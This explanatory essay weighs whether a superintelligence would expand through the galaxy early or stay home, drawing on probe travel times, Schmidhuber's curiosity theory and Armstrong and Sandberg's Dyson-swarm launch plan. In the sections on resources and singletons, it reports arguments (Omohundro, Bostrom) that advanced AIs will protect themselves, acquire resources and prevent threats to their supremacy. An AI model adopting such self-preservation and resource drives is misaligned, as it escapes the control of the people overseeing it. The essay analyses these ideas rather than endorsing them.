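# Would a superintelligence explore the galaxy early, or stay near home until it felt secure?

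## The choice and the distances behind it

A mind far more capable than any human, if it could build spacecraft able to reach other stars, would have to decide when to send them. It could launch them as soon as they work, or first spend thousands or millions of years developing the planets and asteroids around its own star. Astronomers encounter this choice when they ask why the Galaxy looks empty, and philosophers encounter it when they ask what a very powerful artificial mind would do. Few of them study the timing itself, so much of the material comes from related work on interstellar probes, the physical limits of computing and the goals of artificial agents.

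Suppose a superintelligence has arisen on a planet of a Sun-like star, in roughly the Sun's position in the Galaxy. It controls its home system (the star, its planets and smaller bodies), and no rival there can stop it. It has just completed a working design for a probe that can reach another star and operate there without help, and must decide whether to launch one now.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no single person can, but they do not qualify because they are not intellects and they do much worse than a person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. The definition does not specify the hardware, so a network of computers spread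 over several planets could count.

The superintelligence in the example is also a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. He adds that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach. A superintelligence that sets up self-governing installations around other stars may therefore give up the position that made the launch so easy to decide on.

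Nobody has observed a superintelligence making this choice, so the evidence comes from physics, argument and astronomical observation, which differ a good deal in strength. Physicists can calculate how long a journey takes at a given speed, but engineers can only estimate whether a machine would survive the trip and still work on arrival. Claims about what a superintelligence would want rest on argument alone. Astronomers have looked for signs that another civilisation has already expanded and have so far found none.

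### How long the journeys take

Proxima Centauri is still the closest known star to the Sun, at 1.30 parsecs (about 4.2 light-years), according to *The Initial Mass Function Based on the Full-sky 20-pc Census* (2023). *The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era* (2023) lists 371 stars and 85 brown dwarfs (bodies too light to shine by fusing ordinary hydrogen) within about 33 light-years. At that density, there would be roughly 10,700 stars within 100 light-years of the Sun, close to the 10,000 or so target systems that Ivliev (2026) assumes for the same region in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*.

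According to ESA's *Anatomy of the Milky Way* (2018), the Galaxy's disc is about 100,000 light-years wide and contains a few hundred billion stars, with the Sun about halfway out from the centre. A probe launched from here would have to travel about 75,000 light-years to reach the far rim. The table uses the full width as a round upper figure.

| Speed | To Proxima Centauri | To a star 100 light-years away | Across the Galaxy | Crossing as a share of 10 billion years |
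|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of light speed | 424 years | 10,000 years | 10 million years | 0.1% |
| 10% of light speed | 42 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 0.01% |
| 99% of light speed | 4.3 years | 101 years | 101,000 years | 0.001% |

These are distances divided by speeds, with nothing added for acceleration, braking or stops, and they leave aside the energy that each launch takes.

The 10 billion years in the last column slightly understates the Galaxy's age. Its old, thick disc began to form about 13 billion years ago, and most of the stars in that disc formed about 11 billion years ago, according to *A time-resolved picture of our Milky Way's early formation history* (2022). In *A two-stage settling of the Milky Way disk*, Mirabal, Gallart and colleagues (2026) worked out stellar ages from the colours and brightnesses of nearby stars and compared how far stars of each age spread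 above and below the plane of the disc. They found that the disc settled very fast until 10.85 billion years ago and has thinned only gradually since. So the Galaxy has had a fairly settled disc of stars for more than 10 billion years, long enough for a probe at 1% of light speed to cross it a thousand times.

Even a present-day spacecraft moves fast enough to cross the Galaxy in less than a fifth of the Galaxy's age. Voyager 1 travels at about 61,000 kilometres an hour, as IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* reports, which is less than 0.006% of light speed. At that rate it would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to Proxima Centauri and 1.8 billion years to cross the Galaxy.

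Voyager 1 also shows, on a small scale, light lag, the delay that the speed of light imposes on messages between distant places. In November 2026, after 49 years of flight, the probe was one light-day from Earth. An engineer who sends it a command now waits two days for the response, and according to IBTimes UK, this slowed the search for the cause of a data fault that same month. A question and its answer would take eight and a half years with an installation at Proxima Centauri, and 150,000 years with one at the far rim of the galaxy. A superintelligence can give its distant machines goals and rules before they leave, but it cannot supervise them, so they will have to decide for themselves what to do in a crisis.

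### What copying at each stop changes

Visiting everything in the Galaxy is harder than crossing it once, and a superintelligence that had to build every probe at home would need either a very long time or a very large fleet. *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes* (2009) reports simulations of probes that cannot copy themselves: 4 probes needed about 12 billion years to explore a quarter of the Galaxy, and 8 probes needed about 3 billion. Only a fleet of 256 probes, each carrying 256 smaller ones, brought the time down to between 40 and 60 million years. Slower probes would be needed in far greater numbers. *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales* (2012) estimates that exploring the Galaxy in a billion years would take 100 billion Voyager-like probes, or about one for every star by that paper's count.

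A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds on arrival. If the superintelligence launches one, the probe makes a copy at the first star, and the two leave for two new stars, where each makes another. After 9 rounds there are 512 probes, more than there are stars in the 10-parsec census. After 14 rounds there are over 16,000, and after 37 there are more than 100 billion. The home system has to build only the first probe because, as Wiley (2011) explains in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, replication shifts the burden of building the rest onto the mission itself.

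The number of probes cannot keep doubling, though. Bostrom points out that expansion at or below light speed can grow at most with the cube of time, because that is how fast the volume of a growing sphere increases. Suppose each hop is 5 light-years at 10% of light speed, so that a round takes 50 years even if construction takes no time. After 11 rounds there would be 2,048 probes, all within 55 light-years of home. At the density of the local census, a sphere of that size holds about 1,800 stars, so there would already be more probes than stars to visit. From then on the pace depends on how fast the outer edge moves, and once the expanding region is wider than the disc is thick, growth slows again to the square of time. Copying removes the need to build billions of probes at home, but the probes still have to cross the distances in the table.

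Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated probes exploring a box of 200,000 stars. In one set of runs, the probes flew under their own power at 0.003% of light speed. A lone probe took about 10 billion years to visit every star, while a self-replicating probe and its descendants took between 5 and 10 million years. In another set, the probes picked up speed from each star's motion as they swung past it, and self-replication cut the time from about 100 million years to 1 million.

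Nicholson and Forgan's extrapolation from the box to the whole Galaxy, roughly 100 million years for powered flight and 10 million with slingshots, deserves more caution. The powered figure cannot be right, because at 0.003% of light speed a probe would cover only 3,000 light-years in that time and would need over 3 billion years to cross the disc. The slingshot figure is consistent with the distances, since those probes gradually reach about 1% of light speed. The model also assumes, optimistically, that copying takes no time and never goes wrong, that stars are packed about eleven times as densely as they are near the Sun, and that every probe has an instantly updated list of the stars already visited. They concede that light lag makes such a list impossible.

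Other estimates fall in a similar range. Wiley cites earlier work that put the time to fill the Galaxy at 4 million to 300 million years. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* attributes the same range to the physicist Frank Tipler and notes that it depends on the speed of the probes. Over 100,000 light-years, those times correspond to average speeds of 2.5% and 0.03% of light speed. Neither requires a machine near the limits of physics, provided that it can copy itself.

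These numbers give rise to the Fermi paradox, the tension between the Galaxy's great age and the absence of any sign that another civilisation has spread through it. If one civilisation had launched such probes even a billion years ago, they should have reached the Solar System long before now. Most of the calculations above come from attempts to explain that absence, but the travel times apply equally to a superintelligence deciding when to leave.

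### Exploring and settling

In this report, exploring means gathering information, and settling means using the matter and energy of another star system. The two require different resources. Information can travel home at the speed of light, so a probe sent to Proxima Centauri at 10% of light speed could deliver its first results about 47 years after launch. Matter would have to be flown back, so a settled system's matter and energy are mostly used there, and the owner learns the results years or millennia later.

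In *The Superintelligent Loner*, Kevin Hand (2015), then deputy chief scientist for Solar System exploration at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, distinguishes exploration from colonization. He asks whether thinking machines would have any motive to explore. He allows that a superintelligence might want to check its simulations against the real universe, but he thinks such experiments "don't necessitate colonization". NASA's robots study other planets without preparing them for settlers. A superintelligence curious about black holes could likewise send a fleet of robots into one and stay where it was.

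Wiley holds that for a civilisation made of computers there is no difference between exploration and colonisation, because a ship that reaches a new system begins to populate it and at the same time starts building the next ships. Such a civilisation could do this, but it wouldn't have to, because a probe can also arrive, look around, transmit and do nothing else.

Probes that copy themselves blur the line between exploring and settling, because they have to take raw material from the places they visit, perhaps from comets or a planet's atmosphere. Such a probe still counts as an explorer as long as it uses that material to gather information and pass it on. If it stays to build computers for some other purpose, it has become a settler.

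### Four positions, and a mixed one

Writers on the subject often run together four positions that need separate defences.

- Explore for knowledge. The superintelligence sends probes because the universe contains things that it cannot work out at home. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) takes this line and presents self-replicating probes as the way to maximise what the sending civilisation learns, since they search the Galaxy completely.
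- Expand for resources. Nearly all matter and energy lies outside any one home system, and almost any large project could use more of both. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives his estimate of what could be done with everything that space colonisation might eventually bring within reach: at least 10^85 computational operations.
- Wait until secure. The superintelligence means to leave, but only after it has reached a level of capability at which it judges leaving safe enough. This report calls that level the secure threshold. One demanding version sets it at the point where each kilogram of matter at home does as much useful computation as physics allows.
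- Never leave. The home system, or one like it, is enough. Hand argues that at some point the matter and energy around a single star should suffice for any calculation, and that a machine able to repair itself has no need to reproduce.

Wanting knowledge or resources gives a superintelligence a reason to explore the Galaxy, but does not determine when it would leave. One that wanted every star could still wait a million years before its first launch, and one that cared only for knowledge could launch immediately. An argument that expansion is useful therefore does not show that early expansion is useful. The literature on the Fermi paradox often moves from the first claim to the second because a delay of a million years is negligible on the timescales involved.

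The two stay-at-home positions are just as easy to confuse. The futurist John Smart's transcension hypothesis, as Ivliev summarises it, is that advanced civilisations move inward toward dense, efficient computation instead of outward. This differs from waiting, which means moving inward first and outward later, though people sometimes cite the hypothesis in favour of waiting. Staying home can also include occasional travel. Hand accepts that a star like the Sun will force its inhabitants out in several billion years, and he expects one move, to a small red star that burns steadily for much longer. He would also send robots to the black hole.

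That points to a mixed option of sending small probes early while keeping most activity at home. In Ivliev's version, the launching civilisation sends one probe of about 10 kilograms to each of the roughly 10,000 systems within 100 light-years, at a rate of one a year for 10,000 years. If each successful probe then builds two or three more from local material, there could be between a million and a billion working sites within a few million years. Ivliev describes this as bounded growth, with the home civilisation able to shut down any site. That is hard to guarantee, because an order travelling at light speed would take up to a century to reach even the first 10,000 systems. With a billion sites, most activity may also no longer be at home. How small the mixed option stays depends on what the superintelligence allows its probes to build, which it has to decide before the first one leaves.

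## Exploring for its own sake

A superintelligence might send out probes to learn because it values knowledge for its own sake (a final goal) or because knowledge serves something else it wants (an instrumental goal). If it valued knowledge for its own sake, it would keep surveying planets as long as it learned anything from them. A superintelligence that wanted knowledge to protect its home system would stop once no likely finding could change what it did.

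It isn't obvious where a final goal of the first kind would come from. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019), an article about artificial minds aboard star probes, suggested that a superintelligence that developed out of data-gathering machines might treat data gathering as the supreme good, and survival and growth as secondary. That is speculation. Designers could also build in curiosity on purpose, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has been publishing methods for doing so since 1990.

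### A reward for better compression

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an agent that stores everything it has observed. One part of the agent, the compressor, looks for regularities in that record and uses them to rewrite it in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity, for example, is a short formula that replaces many separate measurements of falling apples and much else. Each time the compressor finds a shorter version, the agent receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. Another part, the controller, learns to choose the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

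Schmidhuber treats compression as a measure of understanding because a regularity that shortens the record of the past usually also helps predict the future. He defines the beauty of data, B, as how easily an agent can compress them, and their interestingness as the rate at which B changes over time, ∂B/∂t. Data can therefore be beautiful but uninteresting if the agent already understands them.

Suppose such an agent watches three instruments, each of which delivers a million bits.

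- The first delivers only zeros, and the agent already knows that it will. "A million zeros" takes a few dozen bits to write down, today and tomorrow, so the agent saves nothing and earns nothing.
- The second delivers the results of coin tosses. The agent needs about a million bits to record them, and a century of study won't reduce that number, so again it earns nothing.
- The third repeats one random-looking string of 1,000 bits a thousand times. At first the agent takes it for noise and spends a million bits on it. Once it notices the repetition, it can store the string once with an instruction to repeat it, in perhaps 1,100 bits, and it earns a reward for nearly 999,000 saved bits. From then on the third instrument is as dull as the first.

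Schmidhuber's examples of boring data are a dark room and a screen of white noise. The noise is more instructive, because an agent that sought out whatever it predicted worst would watch the screen forever. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) call this the "Noisy TV" problem in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*.

### Would the Galaxy stay interesting?

A curious agent of this kind would not want to visit every star in the Galaxy. Much of what a probe sent back would be as predictable as the zeros, such as orbits that follow laws the agent already knows. Much of the rest would be as random as the coin tosses, such as the exact position of every boulder on a moon. After studying thousands of small red stars with two rocky planets, the agent would probably learn very little from another.

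Herrmann and Schmidhuber distinguish three cases when an agent adds a new object to what it already knows. The object may be noise relative to the agent's existing model, have a pattern of its own, or contain structure that also shortens the description of older data. They regard the third case as the most interesting. Life that arose independently of Earth's would be a good candidate for it, because the agent could compare the two and see which features of its home biology follow from chemistry and which are accidents.

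Herrmann and Schmidhuber also prove that the chance of a further breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and they find the same trend in experiments with three simple kinds of universal computer. Their proof concerns an agent that spends more and more computing time on a fixed body of data, so it doesn't show that an agent surveying stars would give up after a long run of dull ones. It applies more closely to a superintelligence at home, studying what it has already recorded. After a long time without discoveries, more thought about the same data will probably produce few, and new observations become more promising. Even a probe to the nearest star would take decades to return its first results, so a curious superintelligence would do well to launch before discoveries at home become rare.

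In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, Schmidhuber predicts that curious AIs will leave Earth, build self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt and transform the whole Galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. If that means 300,000 years, they would have to spread at about a quarter of light speed to reach the far rim from here. He also writes that some AIs will remain fascinated with life at least until they fully understand it, as his theory would suggest.

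Schmidhuber expects AIs to leave home mainly for resources. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he says that artificial scientists will go where most of the matter and energy is, to build more and bigger AIs. His forecast therefore lends less support to exploration for knowledge than one might expect from a theorist of curiosity. He also expects a great variety of competing AIs instead of a singleton, and competitors may hurry to leave whether they are curious or not.

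### What telescopes at home could see

A superintelligence that wanted knowledge would first ask how much it could see without travelling. In *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets*, Turyshev (2025) calculates what it would take to map an Earth-sized planet 10 parsecs (33 light-years) away in a coarse grid of 10 by 10 pixels. The telescope would need a mirror at least 162 kilometres wide, or an array of smaller mirrors spanning 133 kilometres. A mirror of 100 square metres would catch only about four photons a second from the entire planet in the band of wavelengths he considers, or one every 25 seconds for each pixel. He concludes that no conventional telescope yet proposed could make the map within a human lifetime.

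Those limits apply to human engineers, but a superintelligence could build on a much larger scale without leaving home. The necessary width grows in proportion to the distance and to the number of pixels across the planet. By Turyshev's formula, an array 22 million kilometres across, about a seventh of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, could in principle separate points a metre apart on an Earth-sized planet at Proxima Centauri's distance. If the planet were as bright as the Earth, collecting one photon a second from each square metre of it would take mirrors with a combined area larger than Asia.

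Using the Sun as a lens would take fewer resources than building one as powerful. The Sun's gravity bends passing light, and rays that graze its surface from opposite sides meet about 548 astronomical units (AU) away, or 548 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-like Exoplanets with the Solar Gravitational Lens* (Turyshev, 2026) simulates what a one-metre telescope at 650 AU could recover of an Earth-sized planet 30 parsecs (98 light-years) away, using an Apollo 17 photograph of the Earth as the test scene. The planet's image there is 1.3 kilometres across, so the telescope has to fly through it and measure the light at 16,384 points about 10 metres apart. At half an hour per point, the total exposure time is 341 days.

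Each point corresponds to a patch of the planet about 100 kilometres wide, and after processing, the simulated map showed details as small as 200 to 230 kilometres, enough to make out continents. An ordinary mirror would have to be more than 6,000 kilometres wide to match the 100-kilometre pixels at that distance.

The simulation favours the method in several ways. The Sun's outer atmosphere is about 77,000 times as bright as the planet's signal, and Turyshev assumes that the instrument can separate the two. The planet's rotation and moving clouds blur the map unless the processing allows for them. He adds that the result does not show that a spacecraft could get there or send its data back. *Peeking under the clouds* (2025) examines whether the pictures would be good enough to justify the effort.

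Aiming the telescope is also awkward. According to *Ultra-High-Resolution Astronomy with the Solar Gravitational Lens* (2026), turning the view by one degree means moving the telescope sideways by about 10 AU. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025) points out that one telescope could therefore study only one or a few systems. A superintelligence could instead build one for each of the roughly 10,000 systems within 100 light-years. The telescopes would be 650 AU from the Sun, about a four-hundredth of the way to Proxima Centauri. A craft moving at 10% of light speed would travel 650 AU in under six weeks.

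From home, a superintelligence could look for oxygen and methane in a planet's air, follow its seasons and, with large enough telescope mirrors, find buildings on its surface. But it would need equipment at the planet to examine the chemistry inside a cell, drill through an ice shell into the ocean below, find a machine that stopped working a hundred million years ago and now lies under sediment, or run experiments on what it saw. If it wanted samples at home, it would also have to wait for a return flight.

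Centauri Dreams describes a classification of AI probes by Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter, who expect observers to study a target well by telescope before launching a probe, so that it can leave with detailed objectives. Their more capable "Philosopher" probe would decide on arrival what to investigate and design its own equipment. They also suggest transmitting an AI to a machine already at the target, letting it make its observations and then transmitting it home. This would avoid the light lag between the AI and what it was studying, but somebody would first have to deliver the machine.

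### Scouting for danger

Curiosity alone gives little reason to hurry, because most planets will still be there in a million years and a patient superintelligence could enjoy learning about them then. But a danger may arrive before the superintelligence has found out that it exists. A cautious superintelligence may therefore want to send scouts early, even if it has decided to stay home until it is secure. Of the arguments for exploring, the need to find dangers matters most in deciding when to leave.

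Suppose there is a 10% chance that an extinct civilisation left dormant weapons in a system 20 light-years away, hidden too well for any telescope to detect. If the weapons exist and the home system has no defence, they will eventually cause a loss of 100 units. A complete defence takes 20 units. A scout takes 1 unit and will show for certain whether the weapons exist.

| Choice | Loss if the weapons exist (10%) | Loss if they do not (90%) | Expected loss |
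|---|---|---|---|
| Build no defence | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Build the defence now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Send a scout, then build only if it finds weapons | 21 | 1 | 3 |

Without a scout, the superintelligence's best choice is to build no defence and accept an expected loss of 10. A scout reduces the expected loss to 3. The whole gain comes from the one case in ten in which the scout's report leads the superintelligence to build a defence.

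The numbers are invented, but varying them shows what the argument depends on. If telescopes could first bring the probability down from 10% to 1%, building nothing would have an expected loss of 1 and scouting 1.2, so the scout would no longer be worth sending. It would also not be worth sending if it had more than about a 7% chance of leading something hostile back to the home system. If no defence were possible, the scout would be useless for this purpose because its report would change nothing.

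The scout's report must also arrive in time. At 10% of light speed, the scout takes 200 years to travel 20 light years, and its message takes another 20 years to return, so a superintelligence that waits to launch until it is worried may get the report too late. The scout also can't warn of a burst of radiation already on its way, because its message travels no faster than the burst, although it might recognise the conditions that lead to one.

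A harder problem is that the example starts with a named danger and a probability, while a cautious superintelligence also fears dangers it has not thought of, which nobody can list. Curiosity may be useful as a means of finding them. Schmidhuber argues that designers should build curiosity into agents with limited computing power because outside rewards are often too rare to learn from. A catastrophe is an extreme case, since the agent may not survive the first one to learn from it. A scout that investigates whatever it cannot yet explain, but expects to be able to, has some chance of finding a danger that nobody told it to look for. Schmidhuber acknowledges that his approach ignores the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat", which could happen if a scout investigated dormant weapons.

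Ivliev also counts risk management and scientific observation among the reasons for a machine civilisation to expand. He is replying to Sergey Popov, who argues that civilisations that leave major decisions to rational AIs may lose interest in spreading through the Galaxy if they were drawn to it mainly by prestige or romance. Popov may well be right about prestige, but a superintelligence could still want to explore for early warning of threats, even if it cared about neither.

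### Learning enough at home

One objection is that a superintelligence could simulate other worlds instead of visiting them. Hand allows only that it might want to check its simulations against the real universe, and the compression theory helps to show how much checking it would need. If its model of physics and biology was complete, it could simulate millions of biospheres, and the details of any real one would be accidents, as unrewarding as coin tosses. If the model was missing something, real data would contain patterns that the simulations lacked. To find out which was true, the superintelligence would need observations it had not used to build the model. These would have to come from a varied sample of worlds, perhaps a few hundred, which is far short of the whole Galaxy. Simulation is a much poorer substitute for scouting, because it cannot reveal whether a particular system contains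 weapons.

A curious superintelligence might also find enough to study near home. Schmidhuber says the drive for compression motivates pure mathematicians, among others, and their work requires no space travel. His agent also loses interest in things that take more effort to understand than the alternatives, which is a reason not to study anything light-years away. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe a cycle in which a system invents problems, learns from them and invents new ones, ideally without end. But they warn that naive versions of this cycle lead to model collapse, in which a system that keeps learning from its own output deteriorates. They regard the choice of fruitful problems as unsolved, and nobody knows whether a mind could keep itself interested this way for a million years.

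In any case, a few probes would take few resources away from the mathematics. At 10% of light speed, a 10-kilogram probe like Ivliev's carries 4.5 × 10^15 joules of kinetic energy. A square kilometre of perfect solar panels at the Earth's distance from the Sun would collect that much in about five and a half weeks. The objection is stronger against a survey of the whole Galaxy, because the later visits would use as many resources as the first ones and yield less knowledge.

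The last objection is that a superintelligence need not be curious for its own sake, and Schmidhuber's theory does not imply that it would be. He presents curiosity as something to build in, and writes that the real goal of many cognitive systems is to solve externally given problems. He expects a sufficiently general learner to develop curiosity on its own only to the extent that it helps. A superintelligence with an unrelated final goal would then explore only until no likely discovery could change its plans.

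Such a superintelligence would probably scout its neighbourhood and leave most of the Galaxy for later. A danger that sets out today from 50,000 light-years away needs at least 50,000 years to arrive, and a better probe launched in a thousand years may well reveal more about it than one launched now. Dangers within a few dozen light-years could arrive much sooner, so a cautious mind would have reason to visit the nearest few hundred systems early.

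## Expanding early for resources

A superintelligence would eventually finish scouting for danger, but it might never stop collecting matter and energy. Several writers expect it to spread through the Galaxy whatever its designers built it to do.

### How different goals lead to the same needs

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently, unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies. The last two tendencies favour different choices about whether to expand early, because a superintelligence acquires more matter by leaving home but gets more out of each kilogram by developing what it already has.

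In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) bases the argument on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might want only to calculate decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

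Suppose a superintelligence wants to calculate as many decimals of pi as it can. It has a reason to protect itself, because the calculation ends if something destroys it, and a reason to improve its technology, because better hardware produces more decimals. Once its technology can turn any kind of matter into computers, it also has a reason to collect asteroids, because each one means more decimals. An agent that wants paperclips, or as many happy lives as possible, has the same reasons, and none of these agents has to value survival, technology or asteroids for their own sake.

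Bostrom extends the argument to a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. It could use matter from elsewhere to build computers that work out better ways to run the planet, and to build stronger defences around it. He adds that obtaining this matter would take very little effort, because the superintelligence would need to make only one successful self-replicating probe, so expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of little use. Bostrom expects a sphere of infrastructure to grow outward from the home planet at some fraction of light speed.

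### From useful to urgent

To show that the superintelligence should launch early, the argument needs four more premises.

- The matter is useful where it lies. Decimals of pi count equally wherever a machine calculates them. A superintelligence that cares only about its home planet gains less because of light lag.
- Taking the matter costs little compared with what it yields.
- An early launch is safe enough. The probe must not turn into a rival, for example, or lead an enemy back to the home system.
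- Waiting loses something that the superintelligence cannot recover later. If it doesn't, the superintelligence could launch in a thousand years and end up with the same matter.

Bostrom mainly argues that expansion would take few resources. He concedes in a note that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could threaten it. Self-replicating machines that make their own decisions light-years away seem to be such a technology. He also observes that the expansion of space will eventually put remote regions out of reach, and that competitors may claim resources before a late starter gets to them. But a singleton with no rivals in sight would lose little by delaying briefly. If the pi calculator can use another star for 10 billion years, arriving a thousand years late would make it miss one ten-millionth of the decimals it could have calculated there. It should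 therefore wait if waiting improves the probe's chance of success by more than one part in ten million.

*Superintelligence 8* describes the "wise singleton" in Bostrom's 2014 book as patient and alert to existential risks. Bostrom thinks such an agent would need surprisingly little capability to take over much of the accessible universe, and that human intelligence would be enough. *How big is the cosmic endowment*, a web post that reprints a passage from the same book, gives another reason for patience. The same resources might yield orders of magnitude more computation if their owner waited for the universe to cool. A superintelligence could therefore claim matter early and leave most of it unused for a very long time.

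### Six hours of sunlight

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) provides the most detailed support for the premise that expansion takes few resources. Armstrong and Sandberg examine what it would take to send replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and that machines will be able to do any task without human help.

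The project starts on Mercury with one square kilometre of solar panels. The panels turn a third of the sunlight into usable power, and a tenth of that power is used to throw rock into space, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram. At those rates, the panels lift about 33 kilograms a second. Factories turn half of the rock into solar collectors, and it takes five years to make the collectors and put them into orbit around the Sun. In that time, the first square kilometre of panels lifts enough rock to make about 670 square kilometres of collectors, each of which then powers further mining.

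Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. A simpler calculation, which assumes that lifting a kilogram takes nine megajoules throughout, gives a similar figure of about 36 years. The result would be a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors that together catch most of the Sun's light. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would amount to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

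Armstrong and Sandberg put the replicator, the part of the probe that has to arrive, at 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Their example is the acorn, which can weigh as little as about a gram and still grows into an oak. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas. Fixed launchers such as coilguns, which use magnetic fields, accelerate the probe, so it carries fuel only for braking. Even so, a fusion rocket that can stop a 30-gram replicator from 80% of light speed weighs about 15 tonnes at launch, mostly fuel.

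| Braking | Launch mass | Speed | Galaxies in reach | Probes | Energy for all probes | Time at full swarm power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 231 million | 1.13 × 10^29 J | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% of light speed | 762 million | 1.52 billion | 1.37 × 10^30 J | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% of light speed | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 5.27 × 10^29 J | 2.3 hours |
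| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% of light speed | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 9.05 × 10^28 J | 24 minutes |

The probe without a rocket relies on the expansion of space to slow it down, which works only for the most distant galaxies.

The "six hours" in the title refers to the fusion case, the slowest of the four. During that time, the whole swarm would power only the launchers. Because the swarm delivers a third of the sunlight and the launchers pass on half of that, the probes would receive about one hour's worth of the Sun's output. The six hours do not include the three decades of construction or the flight, which takes billions of years to the farthest galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg also warn that dust inside the Milky Way may rule out launching directly from the Sun. They suggest staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the Galaxy. A probe at 80% of light speed would take about 12,000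 years to travel 3,000 parsecs.

Most of the paper's arithmetic is right, but Armstrong and Sandberg give the kinetic energy of the one-kilogram probe as 5.47 × 10^18 joules, which is ten times too high. Their total for the fleet uses the correct value. One passage puts the farthest target at 4.09 megaparsecs, but the correct distance, given in the paper's table, is 4.09 gigaparsecs (about 13 billion light-years). Their stated density of galaxies also implies about a tenth fewer galaxies than they list. None of these errors affects their conclusion.

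Their assumptions about weight and dust matter far more. A 500-tonne replicator would raise the six hours to 11,400 years. A probe at 99% of light speed explodes if it hits a grain of dust heavier than about a billionth of a gram, so they send 40 to each galaxy to make sure that one arrives. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of the dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to roughly a million billion for the farthest galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg say it would then be hard to travel beyond the Local Group, the Milky Way's small family of neighbouring galaxies. But by their formula, a galaxy a tenth as far away, still more than a billion light-years from here, would need only about 30 probes even with the extra dust.

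According to the study, a superintelligence with only the first square kilometre of panels would need about 19,000 years to collect the energy for one fusion probe, while the finished swarm could launch one every 14 microseconds. A superintelligence in a hurry to reach other galaxies should therefore spend its first few decades taking Mercury apart. That delay is short compared with the time needed to turn the whole home system into the best possible computer, since Mercury contains only about 0.01% of the mass of the planets. Light, slow probes like Ivliev's need less preparation, because the first square kilometre of panels could power a launch within weeks.

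Armstrong and Sandberg's main argument for why a civilisation would expand is that not everyone has to want expansion. Among many groups with access to enough energy, one will want to spread its values or escape the others. The dominant group may then send "police probes" everywhere just to stop that group. A singleton has no such groups unless its own distant installations become rivals. Their probe design would limit that danger, because the probes fly straight to distant targets instead of hopping from star to star. At most two rounds of copying could separate any colony from the original civilisation, so the colonies' goals would have little opportunity to drift.

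### Expanding after technology has reached its limit

In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, the physicist S. Jay Olson (2015) models how such launches would affect the universe as a whole. Civilisations appear at random places and times, and the territory of each grows like a bubble. Olson calls expansion aggressive if its frontier moves at a large fraction of the speed of the individual spacecraft, so probes spend little time at each stop. A second front follows later, where the civilisation has begun to use the local matter on a scale visible from other galaxies.

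Olson holds that once a civilisation has reached the fundamental limits of technology on its home world, it can become more capable only by expanding and coordinating more resources. Until then, it can also improve through research. If so, the reason to expand is strongest after a period of development at home, which partly supports waiting.

Olson's argument supports only a short wait, however. He assumes that technology reaches its limit suddenly, in something like an intelligence explosion, so the delay disappears on the timescale of his model. His argument is also about knowledge, and a superintelligence could work out how to build the best possible computer long before it had turned every asteroid and moon into one. Staying home until that rebuilding is complete needs a further argument, because the superintelligence could add capability both at home and elsewhere during those years.

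Another of Olson's assumptions gives a superintelligence a better reason to finish its research first. He assumes that every civilisation starts expanding with technology already at its limit, so none improves its methods after the first launch or has to fear that a far more advanced one will take its territory. A superintelligence that left with mediocre probes could lose its territory in this way.

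Olson predicts that the few civilisations that expand will end up controlling nearly all the resources. He accepts that many may turn inward, and his model fits the empty sky only if aggressive expansion is rare. We therefore can't infer from his prediction what a particular superintelligence would choose.

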